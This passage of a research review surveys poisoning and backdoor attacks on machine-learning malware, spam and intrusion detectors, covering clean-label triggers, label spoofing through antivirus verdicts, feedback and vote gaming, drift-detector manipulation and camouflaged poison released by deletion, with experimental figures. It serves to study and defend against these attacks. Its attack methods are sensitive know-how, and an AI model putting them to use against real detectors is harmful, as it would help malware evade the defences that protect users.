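A simplified example shows how harmless apps alone can produce such a selective effect. Suppose a detector gives every app a score and flags those above zero. The attacker's malware scores 2, other malware scores 4, and the poisoned model subtracts 3 when the trigger is present. With the trigger, the attacker's malware drops to −1 and passes, while other malware drops to 1 and is still flagged. In the real attack, features shared by the attacker's programs take the place of the lower score. The attack's name refers to how the trigger and these shared features fit together, since the backdoor works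 only when both are present.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, of which 14,775 were malware from 400 families. They trained the detector, a small neural network with 10,000 features, on two thirds of the apps. They simulated ten malware authors, each protecting one family. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, or about 100 apps.

When the attacker could choose features freely, the trigger hid between 74% and 98% of the malware in the protected family. It also hid between 9% and 66% of other malware, so it was aimed much more narrowly for some families than for others. F1 on ordinary apps stayed between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for the clean model.

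To put the trigger into real apps, the team inserted pieces of code taken from harmless apps. They found suitable pieces for 2,171 of the 10,000 features, but many pieces also added other features. The table gives results for the three families they tested this way.

| Protected family | Own malware hidden, free choice of features | Other malware hidden, free choice of features | Own malware hidden, inserted code | Other malware hidden, inserted code |
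|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 23.4% | 92.5% | 13.3% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 8.7% | 79.1% | 4.1% |
| Tencentprotect | 95.4% | 50.0% | 92.0% | 41.8% |

The loss from using real code was far smaller than in the Windows experiments. One likely reason is that the Android attacker could use 2,171 features, while the Windows attacker had 17.

An attacker can aim a trigger more narrowly when the targeted malware family is more distinctive. Tencentprotect and Cussul both share many features with other malware, and the trigger for Cussul also hid 66% of other malware. A defender could make triggers harder to aim by removing features that mainly distinguish one family from another, which would make the malware class more uniform. Only 74% of Airpush apps escaped detection, because they had so many malicious features that a small trigger often failed to outweigh them.

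Vendors often have older samples of a malware family, which should weaken the backdoor. When the team put about two thirds of the protected family into the training data with correct labels, the trigger still hid at least 88% of the rest. But all the apps came from the same period, and the team split them at random to exclude concept drift. In practice, a vendor's model has to classify apps newer than its training data.

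### Why a narrower effect is harder to find

Many detection methods look for a pattern that makes the classifier label almost any malicious file as benign. A selective trigger lacks this general effect, so a defender who adds it to randomly chosen malware will see many of the files still flagged. The model's overall outputs also differ less from a clean model's than they would with a general trigger.

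The results fit this explanation. On the Android data, MNTD reached an AUC of 0.960 against an ordinary backdoor that hid any malware. Against Jigsaw Puzzle, its AUC was 0.518 to 0.545, barely better than guessing, and 0.514 to 0.524 when the triggers were made from inserted code. Three other detection methods also failed.

The 0.960 is a fairer comparison than the 0.919, which came from Windows files, a different kind of model and much more poison. But the two Android tests used different triggers to train MNTD. For the ordinary backdoor, Yang and colleagues trained it on triggers made from the features that point most strongly towards benign, the same source as that backdoor's own trigger. For Jigsaw Puzzle, they trained it on triggers drawn from all 10,000 features. Giving the defender the exact list of 2,171 usable features did not help, and the AUC stayed between 0.476 and 0.515.

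The narrow aim may not explain the whole difference. MNTD also failed to detect the backdoors for Tencentprotect and Cussul, which hid half or more of all other malware. The low poisoning rate and the wide choice of features probably also helped the backdoors evade detection. Yang and colleagues do not separate these effects, but they say the larger choice of features makes the defender's search harder.

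### Hiding a single file

At its narrowest, a trigger can be aimed at a single malicious program. Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) tested this on EMBER in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*. Their trigger was three extra sections, the blocks into which a Windows program is divided, that did not change what the program did. The attacker added these sections to the harmless files most similar to the target malware, and later to the target itself.

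The team repeated this for 100 malicious files from each of 234 families. The attacker needed an average poisoning rate of 3.7% against a neural network and 4.1% against LightGBM to cut the detection rate to 50%. Cutting it to zero took 7.5% and 8.7%, although less than 4% was enough in the best case. Accuracy on the ordinary test set fell by less than one percentage point. The models also missed samples of the WannaCry ransomware at a poisoning rate of 8%.

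Narrowing the target did not reduce the amount of poison needed. The same team also attacked whole families, and 1% poison was enough to cut LightGBM's detection of a known family from 95% to 47%. But that attack could change any feature, including ones that can't be changed without breaking the program. It also did more damage elsewhere, reducing the model's overall accuracy from 98% to 95%.

The experiment also does not show how narrow the effect was. Shapira and colleagues showed that the poisoned model still caught other malware that lacked the three sections, but did not report whether it caught other malware that had them. Since the trigger is the same for every file, the backdoor may also have let programs similar to the target evade detection. Yang and colleagues did test other malware with the trigger, so their evidence for a selective effect is stronger.

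The number of poisoned files required is a more serious problem. In EMBER, 7.5% of the training set is 45,000 files, or about one harmless file in seven. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a fully successful attack would take "a few million" files in practice. At 7.5%, that corresponds to a training set of roughly 40 million files, which is within the range Severi and colleagues give for vendors.

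An attacker might be able to upload that many files, since three million spread over a year would be about 8,200 a day, or less than 0.5% of the 1.8 million samples that VirusTotal processes daily. But the vendor would have to select them for training, and it could reject near-copies or notice that one harmless file in seven suddenly had the same three sections. The attack also works best with harmless files that resemble the target, and their number is limited.

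Shapira and colleagues suggest two ways around this. An attacker could upload the files through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, or hide the trigger in a contribution to a popular code library, so that other developers unknowingly spread it in their own programs. With the library, the attacker couldn't choose which files carry the trigger, and the attack was weaker with randomly chosen files. The attacker would also have to get the contribution accepted. The number of files needed puts the attack out of reach for most criminals, though perhaps not for a state.

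Jigsaw Puzzle is more plausible in this respect. Its poisoning rate of 0.1% would mean poisoning 10,000 files in a training set of ten million, while a rate of 7.5% would mean poisoning 750,000. These counts hold only if the necessary share stays the same as the training set grows, which the experiments do not establish.

### Detectors that read raw bytes

The attacks so far rely on knowing which features the detector uses. Some newer detectors read a program's bytes directly instead of using hand-made features. Vendors may update such a model by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train it on a recent batch of files. The attacker's share of that batch then matters more than their share of all the data the model has ever seen.

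Fine-tuning also makes clean-label poisoning harder. The existing model can already classify most harmless programs correctly without using the trigger, so training on poisoned ones does little to teach it the trigger. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making the harmless files look malicious to the detector. A search program adds bytes that don't affect how the file runs, and keeps the changes that most increase the detector's malware score. The attacker then adds the trigger. During fine-tuning, the model receives files that it scores as malicious but that are labelled benign. The trigger is the one thing all these files share, so the model can easily reduce its error by relying on it.

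This is evasion in reverse, and it works only if the detector and the labelling system disagree. Xin and colleagues checked 200 of their altered files on VirusTotal. The detector gave the files an average malware score of about 0.85, but an average of only about 0.5 antivirus engines flagged each one. Only 1% had five or more detections, which is EMBER2024's threshold for malware. Kamol and colleagues' stricter rule, which counts a file as benign only if no engine flags it, would have kept some of these files out of the training set.

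The team tested two detectors, MalConv and its successor MalConvGCG, and fine-tuned each on 32,000 Windows programs, so a 1% poisoning rate meant 320 files. The table gives attack success rates averaged over five runs. The ranges cover two ways of placing the extra bytes.

| Poisoning rate | MalConv, trigger alone | MalConv, RAMP | MalConvGCG, trigger alone | MalConvGCG, RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
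| 1% | 5% | 65–73% | 10% | 14% |
| 2% | 8% | 63–66% | 8% | 12–19% |
| 5% | 20% | 71–77% | 10% | 15–23% |
| 10% | 31% | 73–77% | 27% | 38–46% |

RAMP's improvement on MalConv is large even with little poison. Xin and colleagues state that RAMP exceeds 90% on this model at a poisoning rate of 1%, but that figure is a strong individual result. The five-run averages are lower, and the standard deviation between runs at 1% was about 20 percentage points. On MalConvGCG, the gain at 1% is smaller than the variation between runs. This newer model limits the influence of individual byte patterns, which the team considers a plausible reason for its resistance. Accuracy on ordinary files fell by at most about a third of a percentage point.

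Better triggers overcame that resistance. The ones in the table were random bytes. When the team combined RAMP with a trigger that other researchers had optimised, success on MalConvGCG at 1% rose from 65% to more than 99%. With another published trigger, success rose from 2% to 82% with one placement of the extra bytes but stayed at 2% with the other. An attacker who cannot test the vendor's updated model would not know which placement would work.

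RAMP also requires the attacker to obtain numerical scores from the vendor's current detector. The settings in the paper imply about 1,000 scores for every poisoned file, or at least 320,000 queries for 320 files. This version of the attack would be much harder if the vendor returned only a verdict or limited queries. Xin and colleagues also did not run the altered programs. They confirmed that 1,000 files of each type still had a valid structure and relied on the design of the changes to keep the programs working.

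### Triggers in network traffic

An attacker can change a flow classifier's input only indirectly, because the classifier judges summaries of many connections, such as how many connections a computer made to one port in 30 seconds and how many bytes it exchanged. The attacker can add connections, which must follow the network protocol, but can't remove those that other software makes.

Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, adapted the clean-label backdoor to these conditions. For a trigger, they identified influential features, chose values that extra traffic could produce, and searched recorded malicious traffic for a short run of real connections close to those values. Software under the attacker's control poisons the training data by repeating these connections among traffic that the defender regards as benign. The attacker therefore needs a foothold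 on machines that the defender trusts, which is more access than uploading to a scanning service requires.

The team tested the attack on recordings of about nine million connections from a university network, including traffic from the Neris botnet. Against gradient-boosted decision trees, the attack success rate reached 70% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and 95% at 1%. A neural network was generally more resistant, as in the malware study. F1 on ordinary traffic changed by less than 0.037 on average, from 0.96 for the trees and 0.93 for the neural network. Success varied considerably between runs, partly because triggers containing more connections tended to work better.

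The attacker needed no access to the classifier. Severi and colleagues chose features for the trigger using either SHAP, which requires many queries, or a simple decision tree that the attacker trains on a small set of similar traffic. On the botnet data, the features chosen with the tree were better on average. They also tried to make the trigger less conspicuous by cutting unnecessary connections, or by generating the remaining details to resemble ordinary traffic. Both versions still succeeded more than 80% of the time against the boosted trees once the poisoning rate reached 0.5%.

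In the more recent *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) report planting backdoors in a neural network with far less poison. They altered 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000. Their public dataset had more than 80 features per flow and four types of attack, including botnet traffic and password guessing. A single feature served as the trigger. Triggers based on the time between packets worked almost perfectly at very low poisoning rates, while those based on packets per second needed much more poison.

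Spelter and colleagues changed values in the dataset, whereas the earlier team had to find connections that would produce the values. Because of this difference, the results do not mean that attacks on real networks have become a hundred times easier since 2023. Spelter and colleagues assume an attacker with limited control over the training data, which does not rule out changing labels.

Their results also show why a backdoor's success rate should be compared with results from a clean model. Small changes to features that the team had not poisoned made one poisoned model classify about 80% of attack records as benign. An attacker could exploit such weaknesses without poisoning anything. Spelter and colleagues therefore compare each suspect model with a reference model trained on data they trust, and look for features to which the two models respond differently.

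## How can attackers corrupt the labels and feedback that detectors learn from?

The clean-label backdoors described so far leave every label correct. But an attacker who learns what antivirus engines react to can push many of them towards a wrong verdict, and a vendor who uses those verdicts as labels then trains on the error. The backdoors' designers were therefore only partly right to assume that no outsider could control the verdicts of dozens of engines.

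*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) calls this label spoofing. Labels can also come from users who report spam, analysts who close alerts and, in some newer systems, a language model. Each gives an outsider another way to influence what a detector learns.

### Why a few bytes can flip a label

Many public malware datasets take their labels from antivirus products. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples, including EMBER, whose labels come from VirusTotal results. VirusTotal lets subscribers download the files that users upload and their scan reports. A file that an attacker uploads can therefore end up in someone else's training set, along with its antivirus verdicts.

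Antivirus engines combine several methods but still rely heavily on signatures. A signature is a hash or a short byte pattern taken from known malware, and the engine flags any file that matches it. Changing one byte inside the pattern can stop the file from matching. A learned detector usually summarises much more of the file. One common feature is how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. If an attacker changes nine bytes in a one-million-byte program, each value's share changes by at most 0.0009 percentage points.

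The attacker can therefore reverse the label while the feature vector stays almost the same. One such file has little influence on a model trained on thousands of others. But if dozens of near-copies have the same wrong label, the model can reduce its training error by changing how it classifies the small region of feature space they occupy. The original program lies in the same region, so the model misclassifies it too. Unlike a backdoor, this attack needs no trigger in the file that the detector later examines.

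### Harmless Android apps with malicious labels

Lan and colleagues took harmless Android apps and added a small file that antivirus engines already recognise as malware. The app never runs this file, so it behaves as before. They put the file in a part of the app package that three well-known feature extractors, Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan, do not read, so each extractor produces the same features before and after the change, and only the label changes.

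The team uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. Every app was flagged, on average by 13 of 62 engines. The paper's introduction gives the average as 20, which does not match, but 13 is still well above the four detections that Kamol and colleagues require for a malware label. As a control, the team repackaged 20,284 apps without adding anything, and no engine flagged any of them. In one case, adding a file of just 55 bytes made 22 engines flag a harmless game.

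VirusTotal deleted the 160 apps at the team's request, and the team simulated the rest of the attack to avoid contaminating public data. In the version a journal accepted in 2026, Lan and colleagues state that the attack targets organisations that train a separate detector on the antivirus engines' verdicts, not the engines' own training.

One aim of the attack is to make such a detector worse in general. The team labeled some of the harmless apps in a training set of about 33,000 apps as malicious. At a false positive rate of 1%, a tree model that used Drebin features caught 96.5% of malware before the attack, 96.0% when 1% of the training set had wrong labels, and 94.1% when 10% did. A neural network's detection rate fell from 90.3% to 88.3% with 1% wrong labels and to 56.6% with 10%.

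According to the abstract, 1% poison is enough for denial of service. In the tests on this large training set, the best support for that claim comes from the neural network, whose detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 54.9% to 43.3%, but the standard deviation between runs was 13.5 points. Ruining the stronger models would take far more than 1% poison.

Attacking one chosen app requires much less poisoned data. Lan and colleagues simulated five variants of TikTok, each with one small change to its features, and labelled them as malware. The variants made up 0.015% of the training set. The table shows how often the retrained detector flagged the real TikTok app in ten repetitions.

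| Features and model | Success at a 1% false positive rate | Success at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 100% | 0% |
| Drebin, trees | 100% | 0% |
| Drebin, neural network | 80% | 60% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 90% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 80% |

The outcome depends strongly on the threshold. At the stricter setting, the linear model never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 variants, and the tree model flagged it every time only with 500 or more variants. The stricter setting is probably closer to practice, because the looser one flags one in every hundred harmless apps, which would be hard to accept on a phone or in an app store. The experiment covers only one app, and the team changed feature values instead of building real variants.

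One defence compares each training file's label with the labels of the files most similar to it. Lan and colleagues tested this with 100 variants of TikTok in the training set. The variants were one another's closest neighbours and all had the same wrong label, so most of them passed the check. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time against every model.

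### Flipping labels in both directions on Windows

The Android attack depends on the detector not reading the added file, because a detector that did could learn to recognise it. Yang, Wang and colleagues designed Bi-Iocane, an attack on Windows detectors that does not have this requirement. It can also give malware a benign label and harmless software a malicious one.

Bi-Iocane scans malware repeatedly to find the few bytes that an engine's verdict depends on. Altering those bytes can make the engine miss the malware. Copying a short stretch of bytes from around them into a harmless program can make the engine flag that program. The attacker has to see the engines' verdicts but doesn't need to know anything about the detector later trained on those verdicts.

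The team tested 13 antivirus engines on its own computers. On average, an engine changed its verdict on 91% of the malware after changes to about nine bytes in every million. The lowest rate was 83%, for Microsoft Defender. Making harmless files look malicious worked on only ten of the engines, where it succeeded 86% of the time on average, or 66% if the other three count as zero.

Yang, Wang and colleagues then trained eight detectors that represent programs in different ways, including as file statistics, raw bytes, instruction sequences and images made from the bytes. The full dataset contained 241,070 Windows files. The targets were 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs that the clean detectors classified correctly. A poisoned file was labeled benign only if all 13 engines passed it, and malicious if any flagged it. The table gives the average success over the eight detectors.

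| Poisoned files per target | Share of training set per target | Share for all 60 targets together | Malware passed as benign | Harmless programs flagged | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 54.17% | 58.33% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 69.58% | 71.25% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 83.73% | 80.42% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 85.41% | 81.25% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 96.66% | 87.50% | 92.08% |

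The paper's main result is 92.08% success at a poisoning rate of 0.06% per target. But the team attacked all 60 targets in the same training set, which took about 6,000 poisoned files, or 3.7% of the set. Poison meant for one target may have helped or hindered the attacks on others, and the experiment cannot separate this interference from the effect of each target's own poison.

Two further tests show what 0.06% poisoning can achieve alone. One targeted a sample of the WannaCry ransomware, and the other targeted the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus software. With 100 poisoned files, all eight detectors misclassified the target in both tests. With five, four detectors classified WannaCry as safe and six flagged the Kaspersky program as malicious. These results support the 0.06% figure, but only for two programs.

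The poisoned detectors remained accurate on other files, and their average F1 fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. Six existing defences did little to stop the attack. Even against the most effective one, which removes files with an unusual training loss, the attack had an average success rate of 82.14%. (The paper's results for the individual detectors average 82.9%.) Five of the six defences removed the 5% of files in each class that looked most suspicious. The poison made up less than 4% of each class, so a perfect filter could have removed all of it.

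On VirusTotal, the attack worked for getting harmless programs labeled malicious, but not for getting malware labeled benign. Thirty altered harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 25.9, enough for a malicious label under common rules. Thirty altered malicious programs fell from 52.4 detections to 29.4, which would still give them a malicious label. The evidence that attackers can get malware into training data as benign therefore comes from the 13 engines in the laboratory, not from VirusTotal's full set of more than 70.

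Yang, Wang and colleagues estimate that defeating about 70 engines would require changing only 0.063% of a file. Querying the engines may be a bigger obstacle than the number of bytes. Finding each critical position took about 19 scans per engine, and VirusTotal limits queries. According to Lan and colleagues, VirusTotal also relies on cloud-based engines that outsiders cannot run themselves. A vendor who trusts a single engine is easier to attack. When Microsoft Defender alone supplied the labels, 100 poisoned files per target gave an average success rate of 97.92%.

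The experiment also assumes that the vendor accepts every poisoned file. Each variant differs from its base file by one small modification, so a vendor that removes near-duplicates might discard most of them. Dolejš and colleagues filter their own data this way, using a hash that gives similar values for similar files. The Bi-Iocane team did not test duplicate filtering, later rescans or manual review. The target files were also held out of training. A vendor might already have a well-known malicious program in its training data with the correct label, and the poison would then have to outweigh that copy too.

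### How much of a loss comes from the threshold?

Neither study examines what happens when mislabelled malware changes the detection threshold instead of the model's ability to tell malware from benign files, but the ingestion experiment by Dolejš and colleagues allows an estimate of this effect. After training on malware labelled benign, their detector had a higher threshold and lower recall but could still rank files almost as well as before.

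A standard approximation shows how much of the lost recall the higher threshold explains. Assume that the scores of benign and malicious files follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is

d = z(recall) − z(false positive rate),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For the clean detector, d = 1.62 + 1.85 = 3.47. For the poisoned one, d = 1.08 + 2.36 = 3.44. The curves have hardly moved relative to each other. The last column of the table uses d to estimate what each detector would catch at the original false positive rate.

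| Detector | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | AUC | Estimated recall at a 3.2% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.597 | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.9922 | 94.7% |
| 2.85% poison, lightly altered files | 0.794 | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.9918 | 94.4% |
| 6.73% poison, heavily altered files | 0.700 | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.9922 | 95.4% |

On this estimate, resetting the threshold would restore nearly all of the lost recall. The bell curves are only an approximation, since they put the third detector slightly ahead of the clean one even though their AUCs are equal. The estimate could plausibly be off by about one percentage point, which is small compared with the 8.7 points of recall the detector lost.

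The threshold probably rose because Dolejš and colleagues chose it to keep the false positive rate low. If the validation data contain malware labelled benign, each high score that malware receives counts as a false alarm, and the defender raises the threshold to avoid it. Lightly altered malware still looks malicious and gets high scores, so it should raise the threshold more than heavily altered malware does. This would explain why less poison did more damage, although Dolejš and colleagues suggest a different reason, that lightly altered files lie closer to the decision boundary.

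A changed threshold still harms customers until someone corrects it, but correcting it is much simpler than removing a backdoor. The defender could choose a new threshold using a small set of files whose labels do not come from the incoming feed. However, a new threshold would not remove what the model has learned from Bi-Iocane about the targeted programs.

### Spam reports and closed alerts

In the spam attack of 2008, the attacker influenced the filter just by sending mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested it on SpamBayes, a filter that an organisation might retrain every week on all the mail it receives. The filter gives each word a score. If a share s of spam and a share h of legitimate mail contain the word, the score before some smoothing is

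score = s / (s + h).

In a mailbox with 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a product name that appears in two spam messages and 20 legitimate ones has a spam score of 0.09. If an attacker then sends 101 spam messages containing the name, it appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.83. A common word that started with the same score, but appeared in 200 spam and 2,000 legitimate messages, would rise only to 0.13 if the attacker's messages also contained it. The attack therefore works mainly by raising the scores of rarer words, which often distinguish one message from another.

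Nelson and colleagues attacked an email filter by adding messages that contained whole dictionaries to its training data. Once 101 of these messages were in a training set of 10,000, most users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter on. The attack was not subtle, though, because when the attack messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the other messages combined.

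A narrower version of the attack is meant to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. By adding 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000, an attacker who could guess 30% of the words in the expected message changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the 20 messages tested.

An attacker can exploit the feedback loop without forging feedback. The attack messages were spam, so careful labelling by users would not have helped. Training only on the filter's mistakes may not help either, because an attacker may be able to write spam that the current filter misclassifies.

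To forge feedback, attackers need accounts that the provider trusts. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes how webmail providers rely on users' votes to identify spam quickly. Spammers used large numbers of hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages, which the paper calls a vote gaming attack. The attack causes the provider to record spam as legitimate mail, which lets the sending computers operate for longer. In 2010, Microsoft sued a spammer over votes from phony accounts (Virus Bulletin, 2010).

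Voting is vulnerable because few people vote. If a spam message reaches 10,000 accounts and 1% of their owners report it, the provider receives 100 votes against it. An attacker who controls 150 of those accounts, or 1.5% of the recipients, can outvote them. A provider can limit this by giving less weight to accounts with no record of reliable votes, but a hijacked account may have a good record.

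Security analysts produce similar feedback when they close an alert as a false alarm. Suppose one type of alert appears ten times a month and two of the ten are real attacks. A system that learns from closed alerts would estimate a 20% chance that the next one is real. If an outsider triggers 90 harmless alerts of the same type, and analysts correctly close them all, the estimate falls to 2%. A system that hides alerts below 5% would then stop showing them. Analysts could no longer correct the error through their usual work, because they would not see the alerts that might reveal it.

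This example requires only harmless events that look the same to the system as the dangerous ones, even if analysts make no incorrect decisions. None of the experiments described here measures how well it would work in a real security team. A related attack corrupts the labels themselves. Lan and colleagues cite 2024 work in which McFadden and colleagues made an Android detector worse by corrupting labels during active learning, where the model helps choose which files to label.

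### Choosing what analysts see

A vendor may use a drift detector to choose the few files that analysts review. This second model flags files unlike those the classifier learned from. The vendor then adds the reviewed files to the next training set. To avoid review, an attacker's malware has to pass the classifier without looking unusual enough to reach an analyst.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on both models together in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. In most tests, analysts reviewed the 500 most unusual files from one month, or 8% of the Windows files and 12% of the Android apps. The analysts labelled everything correctly, so the attacker used a clean-label backdoor. The attacker knew a tenth of the original training files and used them to train substitute models for designing the trigger.

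Before retraining, harmless files that contain the trigger must look unusual enough for the drift detector to select them, but afterward, malware that contains it must look ordinary enough to stay out of the queue. Retraining can cause this change because the trigger is no longer new once the detector has learned from files that contain it.

One might expect more poison to make the trigger look more ordinary, but sometimes it had the opposite effect. Yang, Lie and Papernot trace this to the autoencoder inside some drift detectors. One detector, CADE, uses an autoencoder to turn each file into a point in a small space. Training pulls files of the same class together and pushes the classes apart. CADE then compares a file's distance d from the centre of a class with the typical distance m for that class:

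anomaly score = |d − m| / (b × m),

where b is a constant. If the typical distance is 0.5, a file at 0.6 gets a score of 0.2/b and a file at 2.0 gets 3/b. CADE calculates this score for both classes and uses the lower one, so a file counts as unusual only if it fits neither the benign nor the malicious group.

The autoencoder must also be able to reconstruct each file from its point, so different files need different points. Because space near the benign centre is limited, the autoencoder has to spread poisoned files out as more arrive, and it learns to place files with the trigger further from the centre. Malware with the trigger also moves outwards, so it looks more unusual and is more likely to reach an analyst.

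Measured distances support this explanation in some tests. With a small autoencoder and Windows files, one kind of trigger was an average distance of 1.15 from the benign centre after 100 poisoned files, and 2.33 after 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, the distance for the same kind of trigger went from 0.63 to 0.59, which shows no sign of crowding. On the Android data, however, the larger autoencoder pushed such triggers outwards. Triggers designed with an ordinary classifier did not move steadily outwards in the small autoencoder on either dataset.

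Another drift detector, Transcendent, measures how far a file lies from the boundary between the classes. A file well inside the benign side can therefore score as typical even if it is far from the benign centre. Crowding reduced the attack's success against Transcendent too when it worked with an autoencoder. The best trigger for one drift detector may be a poor choice for another, and the attacker may not know which one the vendor uses.

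Against the classifier alone, Windows malware with the strongest trigger succeeded every time, with or without 100 poisoned files. Any benefit from poisoning with that trigger therefore had to come from its effect on the drift detector. With a weaker trigger, 1,000 poisoned files raised the success rate against the classifier from 77.7% to 85.5%.

In these tests, every file that the vendor added to the original training set came from the attacker, because Yang, Lie and Papernot wanted to isolate the effect of poison. In practice, an attacker would have to compete for places in the analysts' queue with files that are unusual for ordinary reasons, and those files would also change what the drift detector learns. The largest Android test added 4,000 poisoned apps at once, enough to fill the queue for eight months at 500 reviews a month.

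An attacker who filled the queue could benefit even if the trigger failed. If 500 unusual but harmless files took every place in a month, analysts would review none of that month's new malware, and the next training set would lack their labels for it. The study did not measure this effect, which would depend on how many places the attacker could fill and whether analysts noticed that so many of the selected files were harmless.

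## When does the damage appear, and does it survive the next retraining?

Poison in a training set changes no verdicts until a detector trained on it replaces the one in service. If a vendor retrains monthly, a file that arrives just after the cut-off has no effect for a month, or longer if its label comes late. The attacker has little control over this timing. Di, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Hidden Poison* (2023) that ordinary poisoning takes effect as soon as the victim trains and deploys the model.

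The damage can be delayed further if the attacker has not yet used the trigger, if the effect takes many updates to become visible, or if other data masks the effect until a later event releases it.

A trigger gives the attacker the most control over timing. After the vendor deploys a backdoored model, the errors begin only when the attacker releases malware that carries the trigger, so the attacker can wait months for a valuable target. But the vendor keeps retraining the model, which may remove the backdoor before the attacker needs it.

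### Damage that builds up before it shows

In gradual poisoning, each accepted step moves the boundary a little. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) instead presents an attack in which accuracy stays close to normal until one particular batch of training data ruins the model.

A model that learns from a stream of data adjusts its weights θ after each batch:

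θ_new = θ − β × g_batch.

Here g_batch is the gradient, the direction in which the model's error on that batch rises fastest, and β is the size of the step. The same step changes the error on held-out test data by approximately

−β × (g_test · g_batch),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Normally the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, so learning from the batch also helps on the test data. If β is 0.1, g_test is (2, 1) and g_batch is (1, 1), the product is 3 and the test error falls by 0.3.

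The attacker alters earlier batches so that each update keeps accuracy up while making these two gradients point in conflicting directions for a later batch. If they become (4, −3) and (−5, 2), their dot product is −26, and the next step raises the test error by 2.6. Accuracy just before that step can be the same in both cases because it depends only on the current weights. The final batch can even be clean. Unlike a backdoor, this attack takes effect during training and needs no pattern in the files that the model later classifies.

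Pang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, after training a network on clean data for 40 passes. In one setting, the attacker could alter only training images. The other setting imitated federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send back updates. There, the attacker could alter the updates directly.

| What the attacker alters | Preparation | Final batch | Accuracy before it | Accuracy after it |
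|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | Altered | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| Images | Every image | Clean | 80.9% | 76.9% |
| Images | Every image | Altered | 81.2% | 70.1% |
| Images | One image in ten | Altered | 81.4% | 75.1% |
| Model updates | 1,000 updates | Clean | 82.1% | 27.7% |

The collapse to 27.7%, which the paper presents first, requires control over the updates. An attacker who can only supply data does much less damage. Some slightly larger drops in the image tests also depended on changing a training setting, which an outsider could not do. In the federated test, the team capped the size of each update. With a cap a hundred times tighter, accuracy after the final batch was 81%, but a cap that tight also slows legitimate learning.

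*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) stresses that the attack also depends on the order of the batches and on the attacker seeing the model's current state and adapting the data to it. A vendor that collects a week of files and shuffles them before training removes that order. Accumulative poisoning is therefore a more plausible threat to detectors that update continuously, but Pang and colleagues tested it only on images.

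### Damage that a deletion releases

In an attack described by Di and colleagues, the attacker adds two groups of items to the training data, the poison and the camouflage. The poison alone would make the model misjudge one chosen target, but the camouflage cancels its effect, so a model trained on both judges the target correctly. Later the attacker asks the model's owner to delete the camouflage. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require organisations to delete personal data on request, and regulators have suggested in guidance that this duty may extend to models trained on the data. When the owner retrains without the camouflage, the model misjudges the target.

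The simplest camouflage is a copy of the poison with the opposite label. Suppose the model gives an item x the score f(x), and training minimizes the sum of −y × f(x) over all items, where the label y is +1 or −1. A poisoned item labelled +1 contributes −f(x), and its copy labelled −1 contributes +f(x). These cancel whatever the weights are, so training proceeds as if neither item were there. When the owner deletes the copy, −f(x) remains and the poison takes effect.

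Such a copy has a wrong label, and a vendor can easily find identical items with contradictory labels. Di and colleagues' main method avoids this by slightly altering correctly labelled items from the target's own class, so that training on them pushes the model towards the right answer on the target.

In one experiment, a linear classifier learned to separate animals from machines in 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker altered 100 images as poison and 200 as camouflage. Under the larger of two limits on how much each image could change, the poison alone worked every time, and the camouflage hid it 70% of the time. Accuracy on other images stayed at about 81.6%, so an owner who watched only accuracy would not have noticed the attack before or after deleting the camouflage.

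Results on neural networks were more mixed. With 300 images of each kind, the camouflage worked at least 70% of the time on four networks and about 30% of the time on two others. These rates count only the trials in which the poison had worked, so the complete attack succeeded less often. The team usually ran ten trials or fewer. On one network trained on larger photographs, with poison and camouflage each amounting to 6.3% of the clean data, the poison worked in 40% of trials and the camouflage hid it in half of those. An attacker who can rehearse the attack in private can discard the failures, so a low success rate is less reassuring than it looks.

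The attacker in these tests could compute gradients on a trained model, but later attacks require less access. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker produces poison and camouflage for a backdoor without access to the provider's model. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a clean-label version in which the attacker uses substitute models to imitate the victim's training and deletion procedures.

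A security vendor may receive few deletion requests, but files leave training sets for other reasons. They grow too old for a sliding window, a filter rejects them, or the source withdraws them, as VirusTotal did with the altered apps from the label-spoofing study. Any of these, or an incomplete clean-up, could in principle remove the camouflage and leave the poison. Di and colleagues tested only images, and it is unclear how well the method would work with programs, which must still run after they are modified.

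### A timer inside the model

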